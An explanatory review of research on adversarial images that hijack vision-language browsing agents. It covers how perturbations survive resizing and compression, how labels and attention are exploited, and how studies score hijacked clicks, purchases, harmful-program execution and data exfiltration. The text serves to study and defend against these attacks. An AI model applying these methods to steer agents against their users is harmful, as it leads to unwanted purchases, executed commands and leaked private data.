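# Universal adversarial images as persistent prompt injections against browsing agents

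## What does a browsing agent see, and what could an image do to it?

A browsing agent, such as Perplexity's Comet browser or Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, uses an AI model to read web pages and click, type or navigate for a user. The model is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Many agents give it the web page partly or wholly as an image. Anyone who can put an image on a web page can therefore supply part of the model's input.

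Researchers have known for more than a decade how to compute adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes that alter a vision model's output while the image still looks normal, or nearly so, to people. Recent experiments have tested whether perturbations in product photos and other web images can make an agent buy the wrong item or run a command its user never asked for. The most worrying version would be one fixed image that works on many agents for as long as it stays online. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on how an agent views a page.

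### One step of a shopping task

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp, and the agent searches for one. The browser displays the results as a grid of lamps, each with a photo that a seller uploaded. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into four stages.

The agent's harness, meaning the code around the model, first takes a screenshot and usually compiles a labelled list of the elements the agent could act on. Some harnesses draw the labels onto the screenshot as numbered boxes, while others keep them in a text list derived from the page's code. The model receives this observation with the user's request and a record of earlier steps, then writes an answer in ordinary prose. It might recommend a click on element 21 and add that this lamp fits the request best. A parser searches the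 answer for a command, keeps "click 21" and discards the explanation. The harness then looks up which element has the label 21, and the browser clicks it. When the product page loads, the harness takes a new screenshot and the cycle repeats.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the same loop as three functions:

$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

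The model $M$ turns the screenshot $I_t$, the user's task $b$ and the history $h_t$ into text $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns that text into an action $a_t$, which changes the state of the computer from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. An image on the page enters only through $I_t$. To do harm, it has to affect the model's text, the parsed action and the resulting state of the computer, and it can fail at any of these steps.

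The attack can fail when labels change. Shops reorder their results, so the lamp that is number 21 on one visit may be number 14 on the next. An image that always produced the answer "21" would often send the click to another seller's lamp. Han and colleagues put this problem at the centre of their study.

Resizing also changes the seller's image before it reaches the model, so a perturbation has to survive resampling. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) notes that most agents of this sort must resize the screenshot to fit the model's input. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises developers to shrink the screenshot beforehand, and ranks this as the most effective single way to improve click accuracy.

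The loop also has features that help an attacker. In Google's documentation for its Gemini models, the application sends back a new screenshot and the current web address after each action, so an image that stays on screen can influence the model at every step. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for injected content, defines an agent's history as all its earlier screenshots and actions. Under that definition, a picture remains in the model's input after the agent has scrolled past it. One screenshot can also lead to several actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for Claude's control of a desktop, describes batches in which Claude requests a click, some typing and a new screenshot in a single turn. It advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put that check before each action, because a batch can finish a multistep operation within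 one turn.

### Screenshots, element lists, or both

Agents differ in how much they depend on the screenshot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies two common types of screenshot-based agent. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot of the rendered page, finds its target in it and gives the screen coordinates to click. A browser-use agent also receives an indexed list of the page's interactive elements, with a role and a label for each, and selects an element by its index.

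Anthropic offers developers a tool of each type. The computer use tool works only through screenshots and coordinates. The *Browser use tool* adds a text version of the page in which every element has a reference, so Claude can request a click on a search button without finding it in the image.

Some agents don't need images. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, offers an interface built on the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers produce for screen readers. Text is precise and takes little compute to process, but according to *Probe to Act* (2026), agents of this kind work efficiently on clean pages and break down when the target is defined by its appearance or is missing from the parsed code. Screenshots preserve the page's appearance but lose its structure. They also limit what the agent can take in at once. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of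 how to tell web agents apart, gives the example of a button below the visible part of the page, which a vision-based agent may have to scroll to find but an agent with a full element list may already have. By the same logic, a doctored photo far down the page does not affect a screenshot-only agent until the agent scrolls there.

A pixel perturbation cannot directly affect an agent that reads only text, although written injections still can. The perturbation can sometimes affect the agent indirectly, through image captions. In the sandbox shop that Han and colleagues used, a separate captioning model describes each image to the agent in words. An earlier attack called VWA-Adv perturbs the image so that this model writes the caption the attacker wants.

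An agent that receives an element list along with the screenshot may still rely on images. The list may contain five lamps with similar names, in which case the model uses the photos to choose among them. The list also doesn't always cover the whole page. Anthropic tells developers to expect Claude to fall back on screenshots and coordinates for canvas graphics, embedded video and elements inside frames from other sites, where advertisements often appear.

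A screenshot does not record who supplied each part of a page. Browsers enforce boundaries between content from different sources, but those boundaries disappear when the page becomes one image. The shop's checkout button, a seller's photo and an outside advertisement all become pixels. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that the model has no reliable way to tell them apart, and cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages. The median site among the top thousand includes 66 third parties.

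### How an image can carry an injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a third party uses content the agent reads to redirect what the agent does. The person harmed is often the user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the attack to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. Anyone who controls a resource the model consults can therefore influence the model.

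Legible text is the simplest way to deliver an injected instruction. The benchmark *VPI-Bench* (2025) tests agents on five platforms (Amazon, Booking, BBC, a messenger and email) with instructions that anyone looking at the screen could read, though there may be nobody watching while an agent browses.

An image can also contain text that people don't notice. Chaikin and Sahib describe an example in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a 2025 post by the browser maker Brave. They hid instructions in an image as faint light blue letters on a yellow background, and Comet followed them after a user took a screenshot of the page. Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers who made text that appears only when software shrinks the image.

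A perturbation contains no readable words at any size. A digital image is a grid of colour values from 0 to 255, and the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to those values under a limit:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, use this budget and judge that people either miss the change or take it for a low-quality photo. Han and colleagues allow 16/255 and Liu and colleagues about 32/255, where a careful viewer might well notice an odd texture. All these changes look small to a person, but they can have a large effect on a model because of how VLMs turn pixels into numbers.

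The effects vary too. Aichberger and colleagues compute an image that makes the model write out a specific harmful program, which the agent then runs. The image in Seip and Hein's study draws the model's internal attention to one product photo among several, without spelling out a command, and the agent picks that product. This attack is hard to catch because the user asked for a purchase and the agent makes one. Seip and Hein think existing filters are unlikely to flag it.

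Papers don't all use the term "visual prompt injection" in the same way. *SnapGuard* reserves it for explicit instructions on the page and lists pixel perturbations separately. Under the definition above, both are indirect prompt injections because third-party content redirects the agent. The distinction still matters for defence, since a filter that extracts text from a screenshot and looks for instructions can find them in a pop-up but not in a perturbed photo of a lamp, which contains no text.

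### Who controls which pixels

Most plausible attackers don't own the page. On a shopping site, the attacker could be a seller with a product photo, and on a tutoring site, a tutor with a profile picture. Aichberger and colleagues add people who post on social media, advertisers, and people who make PDF documents or desktop wallpapers. Liu and colleagues consider project pages and technical blogs, which agents may visit for installation instructions. *WebInject* (2025) is the extreme case, because its attacker inserts code into the page itself to change the pixels that the browser displays. Such an attacker would be a malicious site owner or an intruder, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary seller could do.

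The studies grant their attackers rather different powers:

| Study | What the attacker controls | What stays out of the attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Seip and Hein | One product photo in a grid of five | Its position, the competing products, the rest of the site |
| Han and colleagues | One third-party image, such as a thumbnail or profile photo | The request, the page's code, the image's position and neighbours, the running agent |
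| Aichberger and colleagues | One patch of the screen, such as a posted image | The rest of the screen and the agent's own components |
| Liu and colleagues | One image region at a fixed place on the attacker's own page | The user's instruction, the parser, the model's weights |

An attacker who owns the page has the considerable advantage of a fixed place for the image. A seller uploads a photo once and can't know who will search, what words they will use, which other lamps will appear beside it or which model will process it. This is why universality matters for the threat. A universal adversarial image is one fixed image meant to work across many requests, many pages or many models, and anyone claiming universality needs to specify which. The photo in Seip and Hein's study has to work in any of the five positions and beside changing rival products, so it is universal over layouts, but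 it may not affect an unrelated model. Success on a model that was not used to build the image is called transfer.

The question has three parts: how universal such images can be, how persistent they are, and how preventable the attack is. An image is persistent if it continues to influence the agent after the first exposure. This can happen because the file stays online, the image stays in the conversation, the agent writes something into a stored memory, or the system reuses a cached model state. To prevent the attack, a defender can process the image before the model reads it (input purification) or filter screenshots and proposed actions. Any such defence may reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which nobody has attacked. It also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

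### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate how changing any pixel would alter the model's answer. A black-box attacker can at most send queries to the system. NIST uses "grey-box" for everything in between. Below, the term refers only to an attacker who knows the model but not the defence.

Outsiders do not have white-box access to models whose developers keep the weights private. But Seip and Hein point out that several capable VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, are free to download under licences that allow commercial use. Companies fine-tune these models into their own agents. Seip and Hein test an attacker who builds an image with full access to the public model and aims it at a product whose exact weights are secret. Han and colleagues give their attacker even more access during preparation, including to the agent's source code. Once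 the image is finished, though, the attacker cannot change it, and can neither inspect nor alter the running agent. They present this as a worst case, which is also why NIST studies white-box attacks.

An attack can be both black-box and adaptive, because an attacker can know how a defence works without having access to the model's weights. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses legible pop-ups without perturbations, cannot see the weights and may query the defended agent for at most ten rounds per page. However, the attacker does have a description of how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules.

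### What counts as success

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what the goal was. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between rates that measure different things.

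Accurate success rates for the same attacks can differ fourfold depending on which stage of the loop is measured. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly, scoring their attacks at each stage across 600 cases and five models. The model produced the attacker's target text in 84.5% of cases, and the parser accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%. The intended change to the computer, such as a copied key file or a stopped service, occurred in 20.3%.

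Han and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the browser carries out the click the attacker wanted. They re-tested three earlier attacks by that standard, and the strongest had an average success rate of 17.4%. The low rate may partly reflect the change of goal rather than weakness in the older methods, because Han's team had to adapt each attack to target a click on a particular item, and one of the three was built to steal what agents type into forms.

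The 17.4% figure is therefore good evidence that attacks that influence a model's words often fail to affect the browser, but weaker evidence about how well those attacks do what they were designed to do.

The baselines also differ. In Seip and Hein's shop of five products, an unattacked agent picks the target about 20% of the time, and the altered photo raises this to 83.7%. Han's team kept only tasks in which the unattacked agent chose something else, so their baseline is zero. The same percentage would therefore mean a stronger attack in Han's design than in Seip and Hein's.

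An attack can succeed partially. *VPI-Bench* counts attempted and completed attacks separately. On its Amazon pages, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, attempted the injected task in 47.78% of cases and completed it in 31.67%. Zhang and colleagues use three levels. Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page, engagement that it interacts with that page, and compromise that it does what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake sign-in form or downloading a file. With the SnapGuard detector in place, their standard pop-ups diverted the screenshot-only agent in 76.7% of runs, engaged it in none, and compromised it in 24.3%. Compromise could exceed engagement because some of the pop-ups started a download at the first click, without opening an attacker's page first.

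## How can small changes to pixels steer a vision-language model?

A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so a VLM has to turn both the user's words and the screenshot into vectors before it can answer. For text, the model splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each. For an image, a second network, the vision encoder, computes vectors from the pixel values. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, give a formula for the combination. In simpler notation it is:

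$$y = D\big(E(t)\,\Vert\,V(x)\big)$$

Here $E(t)$ is the list of vectors for the text $t$, and $V(x)$ is the list for the image $x$. The symbol $\Vert$ means that the two lists are joined end to end, and the language model $D$ produces the answer $y$ from the joined list. LLaVA, an open model that many of these studies attack, uses CLIP as its vision encoder. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A matrix then converts CLIP's output into the form the language model expects.

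The encoder usually converts the picture into vectors one small patch at a time. A lamp photo on a results page becomes a few vectors in a long list that also includes the other photos, the shop's buttons and the user's request. Any of these vectors can affect any word of the answer.

An attacker can search for pixel values that make the model likely to write what the attacker wants. Two teams used this method after failing to hide a sentence in a photo by giving the photo the same vectors as the sentence. The text and image vectors come from separately trained networks, and Bagdasaryan's team found no image whose vectors came close enough to those of a written prompt. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result from informal tests. A perturbed photo may therefore contain no hidden sentence that anyone could decode.

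### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A white-box attacker guides the search with gradients, which measure how a slight increase in each colour value would change the probability of the wanted answer. One calculation gives the gradients for every colour value in the image. The attacker moves each value slightly in the direction that makes that answer more likely, then recalculates and repeats.

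Text can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, because there is no token halfway between "lamp" and "desk". An attacker can only swap one token for another, and a gradient poorly predicts the effect of a swap, so the attacker has to try many.

A large number of tiny pixel changes can also add up. If $g_i$ is the gradient for colour value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to it, the total effect on the model's score is roughly

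$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A photo of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 colour values, and the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects point the same way. Random noise of the same size pushes in both directions and mostly cancels out. This is why a model can tolerate a grainy photo and still fail on a perturbed one that looks cleaner.

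Bailey and colleagues compared image and text attacks on LLaVA. With a pixel-change budget of 8/255, their images made the model output an exact sentence in 99% of trials. A leading text attack, which could add 32 tokens of any kind to the request, succeeded in 13.5%. When the goal was to copy the user's private text into an email command, the image attack succeeded in 73% of trials and the text attack in none. The gap was much smaller for overriding the model's safety training, at 92% for images and 82% for text. Strict scoring explains part of the gap on the exact-sentence task, because most of the text attack's failures contained the sentence followed by stray tokens. Bailey's team also expected text attacks to improve.

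### What the perturbation budget allows

Han and colleagues write the limit as a formula for the altered image. For a single colour value it is:

$$x_i' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_i + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_i, -\epsilon, \epsilon),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}(a, l, u)$ returns $a$ unchanged if it lies between $l$ and $u$, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The formula uses a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 120 becomes 120/255. With a budget of 8/255, the inner clip limits the changed value to between 112/255 and 128/255. The outer clip keeps the result a valid colour, so a value of 250/255 can fall to 242/255 but cannot rise above 255/255.

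That leaves 17 options for the value of 120. The budget limits how far each value can move but not how many values can change, so an attacker can alter the whole photo. If all 120,000 values in the small photo had 17 options, there would be $17^{120{,}000}$ possible versions within the budget.

The budget is only a rough measure of what people notice. A change of 8 steps is easier to see on a plain white background than on patterned cloth. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an image generator to redraw an advertisement or product picture so that it still looks natural, and confines additional pixel changes to the darkest 30% of the picture, where people are less likely to see them. The resulting image can differ a good deal from the original in pixel values and still look ordinary.

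How much an attacker must change the pixels depends on the task. In Bailey's experiments, the exact-sentence attack never worked at 2/255 but worked in 94% of trials at 4/255. Making the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome was much harder. On a test of only 20 questions, the image succeeded on 5% (one question) at 8/255, 40% at 32/255 and 85% with no limit. This is probably harder because the image must produce a different answer to each question rather than one fixed sentence. For Han's team, whose goal was a click, success on shopping tasks rose from 73.2% at 8/255 to 93.8% at 16/255.

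### Making the model produce a chosen output

Published attacks have three main aims. The most direct is to choose a target text $y$ and search for the perturbation that makes it most probable. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole text is a product:

$$P(y \mid x+\delta,\, t) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\, x+\delta,\, t)$$

Long targets are harder to produce reliably because every token must be correct. The shorter of the two programs that Aichberger and colleagues made their agent write has 33 tokens. A model that samples each token from its predicted probabilities, with a 95% chance of picking the correct one, would write all 33 correctly only about 18% of the time.

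Han and colleagues traced how the agent's code processes the model's answer, found which tokens reach the browser, and dropped the rest from the target. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

This aim requires the most knowledge of the agent. The attacker needs the model's weights and must know how the agent prepares screenshots, how it formats commands and roughly what users will ask. Because element labels can change, Han's team also recalculated the correct label for each simulated version of the page.

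### Changing how the model describes the image

The second aim is to give the agent a false description of the picture and let it reason from there. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, introduced VWA-Adv, the attack on captioning models mentioned above, with goals such as misstating a product's colour, material or price. Using the captioner's weights, they got the content they wanted into 92% of its captions, without needing the main model's weights. Wu's team points out that captioners and similar helpers often run on the user's own computer, so their weights are likely to be public.

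A second version of the attack uses no part of the agent. Wu's team altered photos until several public CLIP encoders gave them vectors closer to a chosen text and further from an unwanted one. When the team showed these photos to GPT-4o, a closed model, its captions served the attacker in 38% of cases. The method relies on the closed model representing images much as CLIP does, which may not be true of newer models. When Seip and Hein tried it on four open models in 2026, the agents chose the altered product no more often than the original.

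Bailey and colleagues distinguish images that act as instructions, as theirs were meant to, from images that make the model misread what the picture shows. They argue that methods for transferring false descriptions to unfamiliar models can't simply be extended to instructions. This distinction helps explain why an attacker can induce a false description without the agent's weights.

### Drawing attention to one region

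The third aim uses attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each vector contributes to the next word. The model gives each vector $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights always add up to 1, so a region can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose five product photos have equal scores and a weight of 0.2 each. If a perturbation raises one photo's score by 2, its weight rises to about 0.65 and the other four fall to about 0.09 each. Those four photos now contribute less than half as much as before, even though the attacker has not changed them.

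Seip and Hein search for a perturbation that increases their photo's share of the attention on the screenshot. They need the model's weights, because the attention scores are internal to the model. They also need to know roughly how the shop arranges its products, but not the photo's position, its neighbours or how the agent phrases its commands. Because they don't optimize for a fixed label or coordinates, the same photo can work on an agent that names a product and on one that only gives a point to click.

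A high attention weight doesn't prove that a region determined the answer, because a model makes this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Steering attention produced the 83.7% success rate reported earlier, compared with 61.1% when Seip and Hein optimised for a chosen text. But steering attention has a narrower use, because it suits tasks in which the agent picks one of several visible options and doesn't let the attacker spell out a program.

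Different aims can have overlapping effects. Dai's team uses the attention formula to explain how one small region of a page could outweigh the rest, but their search optimises for a chosen next action.

### What stands between the file and the model

An image usually changes slightly between the attacker's upload and the model. The shop may compress the photo, the browser resizes it, and the agent's harness captures the screen, sometimes adds labels and usually shrinks the result. Each step can damage a perturbation, because it is a precise pattern of small differences. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, found that even rounding colour values to whole numbers when saving an image could be enough to break its effect.

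Compression formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, which includes much of a small perturbation. Coarser patterns survive compression better. Some of the images Bailey's team made without a colour limit developed visible shapes and lettering, and these withstood heavy compression.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If an attacker raises one value by 8 and lowers the next by 8, halving the picture's width may average the two changes to zero. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *WebInject* paper, reports that the model Qwen2.5-VL adjusts each side of a screenshot to the nearest multiple of 28. A screenshot 1,000 pixels wide would become 1,008 pixels wide, and even this small adjustment would require the software to recompute the pixels across the whole picture.

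Wang's team also studied colour conversion, the adjustment a computer makes to suit its monitor. In their setup, the screenshot recorded the adjusted colours. When they computed perturbations on the screenshot alone, as earlier attacks had done, and added them to the page's original pixels, the success rate was 0.000 on all five models. When they allowed for both the colour conversion and the resizing, it was at least 0.963. The test was strict in requiring the agent to output the exact click coordinates the attacker chose, but the attacker knew which monitor to prepare for, and a seller wouldn't know that about each shopper.

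Some agents draw numbered boxes on the screenshot that overwrite the pixels beneath them, so Aichberger's team placed their perturbation only where no box crossed it. They also had to ensure it didn't cause the labelling software to draw a new box there. Crowded pages leave less room for the perturbation, and the software found 62 elements on a social media page, compared with 18 on their desktop screen.

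The rest of the page also affects whether the attack works. Wu's team tested this by placing adversarial images built with CLIP into larger pictures. A 128-pixel image in a 2,048-pixel picture succeeded in 29% of cases when nothing else described the product, and in 13% when nearby text described the original image. A 256-pixel image in a 512-pixel picture succeeded in 55% of cases without such text and 38% with it. A small thumbnail supplies few of the model's vectors, and an accurate caption beside it contradicts the false impression.

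All these steps hinder an attacker much less if the attacker knows about them. Han, Aichberger and Wang's teams each included resizing in their calculations, so that the search favoured patterns that survive it. The processing protects best against perturbations designed for a different setup, and an attacker who has the agent's code can copy most of the setup.

### From classifiers to agents

The idea of a universal attack is older than VLMs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, studied classifiers, which are networks that assign a label such as "sock" or "elephant" to a photo. They looked for one small pattern $v$ that would change the label $k(x)$ of most photos $x$:

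$$P\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge r$$

where $r$ is the share of photos they wanted to affect. Each colour value could move by at most 10 of the 255 steps. On 50,000 photos that they had not used to build the patterns, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. Patterns also carried over to other networks, where they changed between 39% and 74% of labels.

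These results are easy to misapply to browsing agents. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team added one pattern to thousands of different photos, while a seller has one finished photo that must work as its surroundings change. The team also counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who wants an agent to buy a particular lamp needs one specific action, which is much harder to achieve.

In 2023 researchers began using altered images to control the sentences a model writes, not only the labels it assigns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, output chosen text or follow an instruction blended into a picture. The models could still answer questions about what the picture showed. The work was a proof of concept that presented individual examples without success rates, set no limit on how much the picture could be altered, and assumed that a user would ask the chatbot about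 it. It left patterns that work on any image to future research.

Bailey's team demonstrated one form of universality. Their images, built to make the model output an exact sentence, worked across 1,000 requests that the team had not used in the search. The same images never worked on a model they had not been built for. The team had AI assistants in mind, but tested a chatbot that received the image directly, without a web page or browser. Success also depended heavily on position. When the attacker controlled a patch in a known place, 7% of the picture was enough for 95% success, even with an exact sentence as the target. When the patch could appear anywhere, one covering about 29% of the picture failed completely, and reaching 98% success took 51%, which is more of the screen than most sellers control.

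Later work filled several of these gaps. In 2024 Wu's team tested complete agents on 200 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site, altering one image that took up less than 5% of the page. The following year, Aichberger's team built images that worked with new requests and new screenshots, although each image filled about a seventh of the screen and stayed in a known place. Seip and Hein then made images that did not need a known place within a product grid, and Han's team dealt with labels that change between visits. Attacking unfamiliar models remained difficult. An image that Aichberger's team built for three versions of Llama 3.2 failed on a fourth.

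## What control over web agents have experiments shown?

Most of the evidence about web agents comes from five experiments. The attacker controls anything from a single thumbnail to the whole rendered page, and an attack is easier with more pixels. A high success rate is therefore more alarming when the attacker has only uploaded one photo than when the attacker owns the page. The researchers also differ in whether they score the text a model writes, the page element that the text refers to, or what happened in the browser.

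### The whole page

The attacker in *WebInject* runs the website or has broken into it, and can change every colour value on the page by up to 16/255. *WebInject* tested five open models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters on 212 saved real pages and 500 pages written by GPT-4-Turbo. An attack succeeded if the model wrote exactly the action the attacker had chosen, by default a click at a random point on the screen. Average success ranged from 96.3% to 97.5% across the models. For comparison, pop-ups with written instructions reached 34.5% at best and stayed below 15% on four of the five models.

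An unattacked model would almost never name that exact point, so the attacker has tight control over what the model writes. It's less clear what this means for users. The researchers computed a new perturbation for each combination of page, request and action. The agent's history was a handful of random actions, not a browsing session that led to the page. No browser carried out the clicks, and a click at a random point might well land on empty space. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers may be unable to change the code of a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

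### An advertisement slot

Dai and colleagues confine the attacker to a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement slot, on an otherwise trustworthy site. This region covers roughly a tenth of the screenshot at the resolution they used. Their 163 tasks come from Mind2Web, a dataset of browsing tasks with stored screenshots of real sites. In one example, the user wants to add the series *The Wire* to a watchlist, but the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advertisement.

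Most of the tests used SeeAct, an open-source agent that chooses each action in two steps. The model first uses the screenshot to describe the next action in words. It then also receives the page's code and matches the description to an element on the page. Dai's team counted the first step as hijacked if the description closely resembled the attacker's or named the same action and element. They counted the second as hijacked only if the agent chose the attacker's exact action on the exact element.

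Across four open models, the attack hijacked the description in 95.0% to 98.3% of tasks and both steps in 70.2% to 97.2%. Llama 3.2 had the lowest rate on both measures. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent that chooses its action in a single step, the attack succeeded in 98.5% of tasks.

The gap between the two steps can be much wider. Dai's team rebuilt the WebInject attack, whose code was not available, and let it alter the full screen. On Phi-4, it hijacked the description in 81.6% of tasks but both steps in only 17.2%, so about four in five hijacked descriptions did not lead to the element the attacker wanted. On LLaVA, the rates were much closer, at 79.1% and 75.4%. One plausible reason is that the attack leaves the page's code unchanged, so a model can still use the code to choose a sensible element, and some models do this more than others.

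These results are weaker evidence about small perturbations because the attack also uses an image generator to redraw the picture in the slot. Without the redrawing, the success rate at the description step on LLaVA fell from 95.7% to 73.6%.

The evidence that people would miss the altered picture is also limited. Thirty participants were shown pairs of screenshots and asked which seemed malicious, and they chose the one with the altered picture in 22 of 300 comparisons. But the other screenshot always contained a rival attack, usually one with visible text, so the study didn't measure how often people would notice the altered picture on its own.

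### One photo among several

In 2024 Wu and colleagues let an attacker alter a single image covering less than 5% of the page, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. In some of their 200 tasks, the attack only has to make the agent accept false information, such as a wrong price. In others, it has to make the agent act, for example by leaving a positive review of the attacker's product before doing what the user asked. A script checks the final state of the site and, where necessary, the agent's answer. Success rates reached 67%, and the hijacked agents included some built on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest closed models.

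Some of these agents also had an evaluator, a component that reviews a finished attempt and can ask for another. The evaluator cut attack success by 23% in relative terms when the attacker didn't target it. When the attacker also targeted the evaluator, which relied on the same doctored photo, success rose to about 20% above the rate for the same agent without an evaluator.

Seip and Hein used a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255 and a photo covering 6.7% of the page. They built a mock fashion shop that displays five products in a row, and tested altered photos of 40 products on four recent open models: Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer named the attacker's product or gave coordinates inside its tile. The average success rate was 83.7%, compared with 20.7% for unaltered photos. Kimi-VL chose the altered product in more than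 96% of trials under every type of system prompt, while EvoCUA chose it in 64% to 75%. A visible label telling the agent to choose the product succeeded only 35.5% of the time.

Seip and Hein left prices out of the shop because a model might otherwise always pick the cheapest product, and they argue that a user's search will already have removed unsuitable items. Omitting prices is reasonable for measuring the effect of a photo, but it leaves the agent with little other information to base its choice on.

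The second mock site, an accommodation service, displayed eight listings, each with a price, a rating and a room type. Each photo took up 4.9% of the page. Average success fell to 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without an attack, and ranged from 25.5% on GLM-4.6V to 89.4% on Qwen3-VL. Several conditions changed at once, so the test doesn't show how much the extra information protected the agent.

### From the model's answer to the browser's click

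Han and colleagues call their attack WebMirage, which is unrelated to Dai's MIRAGE. The attacker again controls one image, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but the attack succeeds only if the agent clicks the attacker's item in the browser. They ran 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the childcare site Care.com, and 540 in a sandbox shop. They tested the open agents SeeAct and WebVoyager and two versions of a sandbox agent, using six open models in all.

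They count clicks because an attack can fail after the model has written its answer. The chance of the wanted click is a product:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{text}) \times P(\text{element} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{element})$$

The attack's success rate is the product of three probabilities: that the model writes what the attacker wants, that the agent links this text to the attacker's element, and that the browser then clicks it. In Dai's test of WebInject on Phi-4, the first two were 0.816 and about 0.21, so the attack could have succeeded in at most about 17% of tasks, even if every click had gone through.

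Wu's team had already proposed a way to measure this loss for any agent. For each message $c$ that one component passes to the next, they ask how often the attacker would win if every later component obeyed it. They call this value $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ and average it over the messages sent along a connection $e$:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

In their example, 80% of the captions that reach the main model push the attacker's goal, so $\lambda$ is 0.8 on that connection. If the model follows half of those captions, $\lambda$ falls to 0.4 on the connection that carries its actions. The drop measures how much of the attack the model blocked.

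WebMirage caused the click the attacker wanted in 85.4% of cases on WebVoyager, 90.0% on SeeAct, and about 96% on both sandbox agents. The headline figure of 91.9% is the unweighted average of these four rates. Because most runs used the two public-site agents, an average over all runs would be about 88%.

Han's team also let SeeAct continue after the click. The agent chose the attacker's item in roughly 7,700 of 8,550 runs, and failed to complete the purchase, booking or selection in only 265 of those. Login prompts, pop-ups and loading errors caused 90.6% of these failures. In the other 25, the agent itself went off course, so it rarely reconsidered after choosing the wrong item.

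In the same study, the attack succeeded more often when its image took up more of the page. On pages with four images of equal size, it succeeded in 62.8% of cases when its image filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This may help explain the weaker results on Care.com, where thumbnails are often small and success ranged from 69.0% to 80.1% across models. Requests there also tended to be about attributes, such as a babysitter's experience, that a photo doesn't show.

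### Why earlier attacks scored so much lower

By the same measure, the three earlier attacks that Han's team adapted averaged 6.4%, 12.1% and 17.4%. The best of them, Chameleon, trains its image to produce one fixed command. Unlike WebMirage, it doesn't allow for changes in the page's labels, which make the command miss its target.

Chameleon is also designed to control the model's entire answer, but this can't explain most of the gap, because WebMirage still reached 70.4% with the same goal. Tracking the labels is probably one cause of the remaining difference of more than 50 points, although the two attacks also differ in how they search for a perturbation.

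The stricter measure also doesn't fully explain the lower success rate in Han's sandbox. Wu's benchmark already judged most attacks by their effect on the site, and success reached 67%, while the same kind of attack on the captioning model scored about 9% in Han's sandbox. Han's agent used CogVLM, an older open model that may follow misleading captions less faithfully than GPT-4o did. The goal also changed from a mixture of false beliefs and actions to a click on one particular item.

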